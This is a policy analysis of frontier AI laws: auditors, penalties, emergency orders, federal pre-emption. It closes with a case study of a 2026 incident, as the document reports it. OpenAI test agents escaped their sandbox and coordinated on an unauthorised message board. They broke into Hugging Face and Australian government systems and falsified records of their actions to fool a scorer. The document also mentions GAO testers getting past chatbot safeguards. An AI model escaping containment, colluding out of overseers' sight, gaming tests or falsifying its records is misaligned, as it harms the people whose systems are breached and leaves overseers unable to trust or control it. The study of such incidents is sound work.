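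### A private market, an agency or evaluators inside the company

Supporters of a licensed private market argue that it can pay competitive salaries and try several methods at once. A single government test may become outdated before officials can replace it, whereas an IVO with a better test can use it immediately. The main objection is that developers will look for the most lenient IVO. Supporters can reply that the threat of revocation discourages leniency. The threat helps, but the Gujarat auditors could also lose their certificates, and many of them still filed false reports. The reply is much stronger if the regulator also chooses the auditor, pays it and checks its work.

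Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, favours review inside a government agency. An agency doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines, and it can use classified information about weapons and foreign attackers. But it may answer to politicians instead. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the federal AI centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer who notes that the article does not represent OpenAI's views, says senior officials fired a new head of the centre within days. It also argues that the administration's voluntary testing programme became compulsory licensing in practice, with requirements nobody knew.

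A legislature can reduce this risk by giving the agency's head a fixed term and requiring the agency to publish its standards. Official testers can also find problems without permission from the White House or the companies, as the GAO, which works for Congress, did in spring 2026. Its investigators covertly tested four widely used AI platforms. In under 12 hours, they got past each platform's safeguards and obtained information that could help with an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The GAO accepted that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. Covert testing is a good back-check because a company can't prepare for it, but it only covers products that the public can use.

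Embedded evaluators work inside the company for long periods. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept them, and Amodei developed the idea in an essay in November. An embedded evaluator could see a new model when staff start using it, months before a yearly auditor would. In his order, Newsom asked officials to study whether California should require all large developers to host IVOs in their laboratories.

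Evaluators who work alongside a company's engineers every day may start to think like them. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Rotation would help. The US nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at every power plant and limits how long each may stay at one site. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, so a statute could give evaluators a right to stay and require the regulator's approval before a company removes one.

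A legislature can combine the three models. The regulator could assign and pay licensed private auditors to do the main audit. A few of the auditors' staff could work inside each very large developer and move to another after a year or two, with limits on what they may reveal about the previous one. A government team could repeat a sample of the tests and make covert checks of its own.

California may come close to this. CalMatters reports that the experts who advised Newsom recommended in November that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill, and consider assigning auditors itself. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that companies would face independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. IVOs would give regulators their unredacted findings,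 according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature would have to pass all of this. Wiblin notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

The experts suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. This recommendation should be changed, because the surcharge would penalise companies for paying for a more thorough audit. At a hypothetical rate of 20%, it would add $100,000 to the cost of a $500,000 audit and $600,000 to the cost of a $3 million one. The state should instead charge every large developer a share of its AI revenue and pay for the audits from that money, so that a developer would save nothing by choosing a shallow audit.

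## Penalties, emergency powers and courts

Better audits are more likely to reveal that a developer has failed to meet a legal duty, but whether that worries the developer depends on the consequences. The table shows the maximum penalties for a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion. The state figures are from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

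| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| Illinois and New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.006% for a $3 million fine |
| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.8% if one violation lasts a year |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 7.8% if one violation lasts a year |
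| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or about $1.4 billion |

New York's legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million in the amended act. The developer in the example takes in $3 million every 34 minutes. Even $30 million would have been 0.06% of its annual revenue.

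Fixed penalties are also harsher on small companies than on large ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer with $20 million in revenue that published a transparency report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. A court could set a lower penalty, but a percentage of revenue would be fairer from the start and would not need updating as the industry grows.

The total federal penalty is also uncertain, because the daily charge applies only while a violation continues. If a company releases a model without a test that its framework requires, a regulator could argue that the violation lasts until the company runs the test. The company could argue that the violation occurred only on the day of release. Over six months, the difference in penalties is about $180 million.

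### The chance of getting caught

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if it gains more than p × F by doing so, where p is the chance of being caught and fined, and F is the fine. Suppose skipping a test lets a developer release a model two weeks early and earn an extra $50 million. A $3 million fine will not deter it even if detection is certain. A $180 million fine will deter it only if the chance of detection is above 28%. The EU maximum fine will deter it if the chance is above 3.5%.

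Doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine, and is often easier. Courts may hesitate to impose very large fines, and even a very large fine does not deter a company that expects no one to check. In the Gujarat experiment, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution after audits became more accurate, although the legal penalties had not changed. This comparison leaves out damage to a company's reputation, which could easily cost a frontier developer more than a state fine.

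There is little enforcement to learn from. The main duties in New York and Illinois have not taken effect. California's have applied since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August, but no fine under either law appears to be on public record as of early December. That could mean companies are complying or that nobody has found their breaches. The Commission took two years to fine X under its platform rules, so the lack of an EU fine after four months is weak evidence either way.

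### Orders to stop using a model

A fine comes after the event and leaves the model in use. The FRONTIER Act would therefore let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the procedure could run as follows.

1. On 1 March the Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this if the danger is too close.
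2. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must by then have issued a final order with a written finding that explains the facts and reasons.
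4. A final order issued on 15 April lasts 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but needs a new finding each time.

A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day can shorten the process. The Secretary would have to decide by 31 March, and the provisional order would lapse a week later unless a final order replaced it first.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to hear constitutional claims. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

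The order would cost a company far more than the fines. If the model earned half of the $47 billion, 45 days without it would cost about $2.9 billion in revenue, twice the maximum EU fine. Delaying court review for 45 days would harm a developer if the Secretary is wrong. But if a court paused an order while it studied the evidence, a dangerous model could keep running for weeks. A reasonable compromise would be to let a judge review a provisional order within a week, but only to check that the Secretary has some credible evidence.

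Such a check would be useful because the legal test is loose. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could apply it to almost any model with serious weapons-related abilities. A court might give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but Congress should specify which meaning it intends.

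The opposite danger is that the Secretary does nothing. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and has good reason to, because it could lose its licence over a failure it did not report. But the Secretary can ignore the referral. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about a referral that led to no order. The bill should require a written explanation for each such referral.

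The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from informal pressure, but an official could avoid the procedure by giving another reason for the restriction, such as export control.

An emergency order is also of limited use once a developer has published a model's weights. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly works with them, but it cannot retrieve copies from thousands of strangers' computers.

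The European Commission has a broader power. It can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it where "necessary and appropriate", and can fine a developer that refuses. It does not have to show that a catastrophe is near, and the AI Act sets no 45-day or 90-day limit. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers legally binding. But a restriction on the European market would not stop a company in California from using the same model for its own research.

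None of the three state laws gives officials an emergency power to stop a model. The experts who advised Governor Newsom proposed one in November, but the legislature would have to enact it.

### Who can bring a case

Only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, according to Latham & Watkins, and California and New York also rely on their attorneys general. In the EU, the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. No US frontier law lets a charity sue a developer for breaking its safety framework, whereas charities could take British ministers to court over the government's climate plan.

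Under the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general could sue for penalties or ask a court to order compliance, for example by making a developer hire a required auditor. State attorneys general who opt in could do the same. This would help if the federal government did not want to enforce the law, but a state cannot sue a developer over a violation while a federal case about the same violation is under way, and a federal case that begins later puts the state's case on hold. An administration sympathetic to the developer could file a weak case and settle it cheaply, which would probably end the state's claim too. Congress could require a judge to approve any such settlement after hearing from the states.

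People injured by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law. A published framework may help them because it shows what precautions the company considered necessary. Allowing private suits for every breach of the frontier laws would add enforcers, but many of the suits would probably be about late paperwork that harmed nobody. It would be better to allow such suits only when a breach contributed to the person's injury.

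### False statements, audits, insurance and public contracts

SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, wherever the company makes them, while the federal bill covers only particular documents. The federal bill prohibits developers from knowingly making inaccurate or misleading statements in a transparency report. It also penalises false information in a large developer's yearly disclosure statement and material misrepresentations or omissions in a very large developer's response to an IVO's assessment. Neither of these two penalties requires proof that the developer knew. The federal bill's clauses on false statements do not mention press releases or incident reports. Other laws fill part of this gap, since lying to a federal agency is already a crime and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them.

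Liability law can also reward good conduct. In California, an audit by a designated IVO may help a developer defend itself in court. This benefit should cover only what the IVO audited. If an IVO checked a model's protections against biological misuse in March, its report should not help the developer in a case about a cyberattack in October, after engineers had loosened the filters. A developer that misled its IVO should get no benefit.

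Insurers could price risk before anyone is hurt. If an insurer thinks a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected loss is $1 million a year. If the developer has no working safeguards and the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the developer could save up to $9 million a year in premiums by fixing its safeguards. However, nobody has the data to tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100 chance.

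A disaster could also cost more than any insurer can pay. US nuclear operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance per site, and they all contribute if an accident costs more. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety.

Governments can also refuse to buy from a developer that has no current audit. For a company that sells a state $200 million of services a year, losing the contract would be a much larger penalty than a $3 million fine. The July text of the federal bill would let states set rules for what they buy, so California could still require audits in its contracts even if Congress displaced SB 53. This works less well when agencies depend on one company's model and cannot easily switch.

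### One federal standard or several state laws

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit, because a state could argue that duties already in force are not new.

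Obernolte and Franklin want uniform rules to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to Ripon Advance. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), agrees. He argues that inconsistent state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses and may lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example is online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can keep to do it.

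His association estimates that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the three frontier laws. Latham & Watkins expect companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit, because the three laws are so similar. Small businesses are also exempt from the heaviest duties.

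A better argument for a federal law is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposes broad pre-emption because states can test different rules and give Congress examples to build on.

The White House has put pressure on state lawmakers without a federal statute. In February 2026 it told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which then died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers wrote to oppose the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act draft. Fiefia says three years is "a lifetime in AI". The July bill covers fewer kinds of state law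 than that draft, but its pre-emption clause has no end date.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft the best federal proposal for frontier safety so far but thinks its pre-emption clause makes it worse than no law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objects that the July bill also gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

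The most serious defect in the July text is that it would displace state laws before the federal duties replaced them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned of such a gap in the June draft. The table assumes that the July text becomes law on 1 July 2027 and that section 9 displaces the existing state laws that day.

| Duty | When the federal version starts | Effect |
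|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | 1 July 2027 | No gap |
| Incident report | When officials set up a reporting system, due by 28 December 2027 | Up to six months without a working duty |
| Safety framework | 1 July 2028 | A year without a binding plan |
| Compliance audit | 1 July 2028 | Six months later than Illinois would have required |

In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill overall, asks that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Congress could do this with one sentence that ends each state duty on the day the matching federal duty begins.

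The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already displaces state AI laws that conflict with it. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado had replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

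Congress has moved the other way. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Trahan's November outline would leave in force any state law that protects the public more than the federal one. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. They will still need Republican votes, because ending a Senate debate normally takes 60 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

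Trahan's approach is better, but someone has to decide which law protects more. The July federal text is stricter on incident reporting, giving developers 72 hours where California gives them 15 days, but California's ban on false statements is broader. The laws should therefore be compared duty by duty. Illinois offers a way to limit duplication by letting its emergency management agency designate a federal law as substantially equivalent. A developer that follows the federal law then counts as complying with the state one. This would give companies most of the benefit of a single standard, and the state law would still apply if Congress or an administration weakened the federal rules.

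### Targets that nobody could have met

A regulator might require safeguards that stop 99.9% of misuse attempts by a certain date, only to find that the best developer has reached 98%. Fining every company for missing a target that none could meet would be unfair, but the models would still be dangerous. The law therefore has to specify in advance what happens if no developer can meet a target.

| Response | Who bears the risk or cost | What developers have reason to do |
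|---|---|---|
| Excuse the failure | The public | Try less hard and argue that the target was impossible |
| Extend the deadline | The public, until the new date | Wait for another extension |
| Restrict the model automatically | Developers and their customers | Build the safeguard, or cheat on the test |

An excuse for missing a target is most dangerous when only a few companies are involved. If they all expect to be excused as long as none succeeds, each has a reason to hold back. The law could require a company to prove it made a serious effort and to publish what it tried. It should also reject the excuse if any rival met the target with methods that others could have used.

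A regulator can extend a deadline and still require progress, as US car pollution law shows. In 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut two major pollutants by 90% by the 1975 model year, although they had no proven way to do it. They could ask for one extra year if they had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. The Environmental Protection Agency refused their requests in 1972, a court told it to reconsider, and in 1973 it granted the year but imposed interim limits. Those limits were strict enough that most new American cars in 1975 had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust. Congress later postponed the full cuts until the early 1980s.

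Automatic restriction protects the public best, but a legislature would probably reverse a restriction that shut down a model many people use every day. Where possible, the restriction should therefore block only the dangerous use. The release of a new model can be delayed, because nobody depends on it yet.

The law should treat fines and restrictions separately. A developer that made a serious effort should pay no fine, because whether a company deserves one depends on what it could have done. Its model may still need to be restricted, depending on how dangerous it is. The restriction also gives companies a strong commercial reason to solve the problem, because the first to meet the target can sell a service that its rivals have to withhold.

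## Testing the laws on the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a real case for testing the duties together. During an internal test of hacking ability, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity to measure the most its models could do. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, was also involved.

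Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
| 8 July | The hacking tests restart after repairs, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
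| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, based on Hugging Face's account. OpenAI says agents began searching outside services for solutions around that date, so the two accounts may differ only in what they count as the start.

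Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI then locked the prototype away and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. None of the frontier AI laws required these steps.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The researchers agreed seven questions with the company, mainly about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and how they reasoned. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credit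 for OpenAI's models. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the inquiry.

Even on these terms, the inquiry changed the public account. In July OpenAI (2026) had said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. They also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, that about 700 of them joined the attack, and that agents had practised falsifying the records of their own actions.

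The researchers' evidence depended on what OpenAI gave them. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for the third visit, including some from the first set. If the inquiry had ended after the two days first planned, it would have covered about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually covered.

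Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. In one case, its analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. A rival's model would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to send its confidential records to a competitor.

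The inquiry's scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security damage went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company responded well. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the week after 13 July, when agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. The public has only OpenAI's word for what the company knew and when. Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

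A law that provides for such inquiries should let the investigator set the period and examine the company's response. It could also require the report to state on its first page, as this one does for OpenAI, whether the company redacted anything important to the conclusions without the researchers noting it.

### Whether anyone had to report it

California had the only US frontier law in force in July. The breach plainly does not meet three of the four parts of that law's incident definition. Nobody was killed or injured, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. On 10 August an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Goyal and colleagues also say the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting.

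The fourth part, on deception, is harder to decide. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Wijk and colleagues have since found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. The agents made these entries to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could argue that this is different from subverting its monitoring, but anyone monitoring the agents would have read the same records.

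The exemption for evaluations probably does not cover OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but the exemption is for tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring hacking skill.

Arnold and Llerena point out that the hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The falsified entries the inquiry found were small experiments and easy to spot, but OpenAI called the whole incident a "warning shot" about losing control of its models. California's answer was reasonable given the evidence public on 10 August, but after 26 August a duty to report is at least arguable.

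New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same argument would apply there, but their reporting duties had not begun. The New York State Legislature text also limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify if New Yorkers could use it. A prototype that never left OpenAI's research systems might not, unless some of the staff or computers were in New York.

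In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models already applied, though the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is injured, and this breach was clearly serious. But the AI Act regulates models placed on the EU market, and OpenAI never placed the prototype on any market. The case for a report therefore rests mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data.

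The FRONTIER Act gives the clearest answer, but it was only a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, with no injury required and no exemption for evaluations. The bill does not define the term, so OpenAI could argue that it lost control of a test and not of a model, but that argument would be weak because the agents spent days inside another company's systems. The bill covers models "used" in commerce as well as those made available, so it probably applies to the prototype.

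The table counts each deadline from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face. It assumes that both models were above the compute thresholds.

| Law or bill | Position in July 2026 | Reportable? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | State says no; deception clause arguable | 4 August |
| New York RAISE Act | Hypothetical | Same argument, if the model has a link to the state | 23 July |
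| Illinois SB 315 | Hypothetical | Same argument | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories, without fines | Probably, through GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Hypothetical | Yes, as loss of control | 23 July |

OpenAI published its account on 21 July, before any of these dates. According to KQED, it also told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. A duty to report the attack on Hugging Face would therefore not have led to earlier disclosure, but it would have mattered if OpenAI had preferred to say nothing.

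### What each duty might have changed

OpenAI could have reported earlier, because one of its teams saw unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. If that counted as loss of control, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would have passed around the end of May, about six weeks before the attack. Officials might have done little with such a report, and its main value could have been inside the company. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. A legal deadline would have given the team a strong reason to tell senior staff. A company could still argue that it had not "learned" something that only one team knew, so the law should treat a company as knowing what any responsible employee knows.

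A legal containment target that required a validated environment would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, so it would have met the target, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

A target for monitoring looks better. OpenAI had software that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too generous, because OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident, and the outside inquiry did not cover safeguards. But even a weaker monitor would have had several days of activity to detect.

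California already required OpenAI to cover internal use in its plan and, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, to send the state its assessments of the risks from that use. Neither duty prevented the breach, perhaps partly because "internal use" does not clearly include testing. OpenAI monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its training runs, but not the tests in which it had removed the safeguards.

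A plan with compulsory contents could have closed that gap. It could also have dealt with impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among these. A plan could require the developer to remove such tasks, or at least to reward an agent that stops and says it is stuck.

On 19 May, METR reported dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. If METR had been a statutory adviser able to trigger an interim rule within 30 days, the rule could have applied from 18 June, about three weeks before the attack. If the government had first taken 30 days to reply, the rule would not have applied until 18 July, after the attack had ended. The warning would also have needed to be unusually specific, because a warning that models cheat on tests might have led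 to a rule about scoring, when the urgent need was to monitor the tests.

An audit that finished in January 2026 could not have examined the prototype, because OpenAI only began the training runs that led to it in May. The audit would also have been unlikely to find flaws that the software's makers had missed, but it could have found that nobody was monitoring the most dangerous tests. A compliance auditor would have reported this only if OpenAI's plan promised such monitoring, whereas an adequacy assessor should have reported it either way. Under the FRONTIER Act's six-monthly cycle, the next assessment would have been due in July, probably too late to help. An evaluator working inside the company in late May would have had the best chance of helping.

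Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, the one Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. An audit might have exposed the missing monitoring, but the ability to shut the model down would not have helped before 19 July, because OpenAI did not know until then that it had a reason to use it.

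### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents also got into Australian government websites, including the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This happened in June. OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

The delay before discovery was therefore between one and three months, and the delay from discovery to notice was between 10 and 40 days, depending on the exact dates. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened the second delay by at least a week. California's 15-day deadline would have shortened it only if OpenAI made the discovery before 26 August. Better monitoring might have shortened the first delay, but no reporting deadline could have, because a deadline runs only from discovery.

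It is again doubtful whether the laws apply. Without an injury, the three state definitions would cover the case only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control clause would probably cover it, but even a prompt report would have gone to an official in Washington. When a model breaks into the systems of a company or foreign government, none of the US incident clauses requires the developer to tell the victim. Congress could add this duty in a sentence and allow a short delay if the police ask for one.

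### The trouble with choosing cases afterwards

One or two cases chosen after the fact cannot show that a law would have prevented harm. A rule is easy to design for a breach whose causes are already known. The Gujarat experiment compared factories under the new audit system with similar ones under the old, but there is no similar company with a monitoring target to compare with OpenAI in July 2026.

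The known cases may also be unusual. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, and OpenAI chose to publish. Mission Local mentions a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. It became public only when Reuters connected it to OpenAI months later. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents there have been, or whether the same duties would have helped.

False alarms are missing from the record too. Suppose OpenAI's staff see 100 events a year like the one in late May, and one of them leads to a break-in. A rule that stopped testing for three days after each event would halt testing for up to 300 days to prevent one attack. If one event in five led to a break-in, the same rule would halt testing for up to 15 days per attack prevented. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones. If the logs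 also included harmless events, readers could see which rate is closer to the truth.
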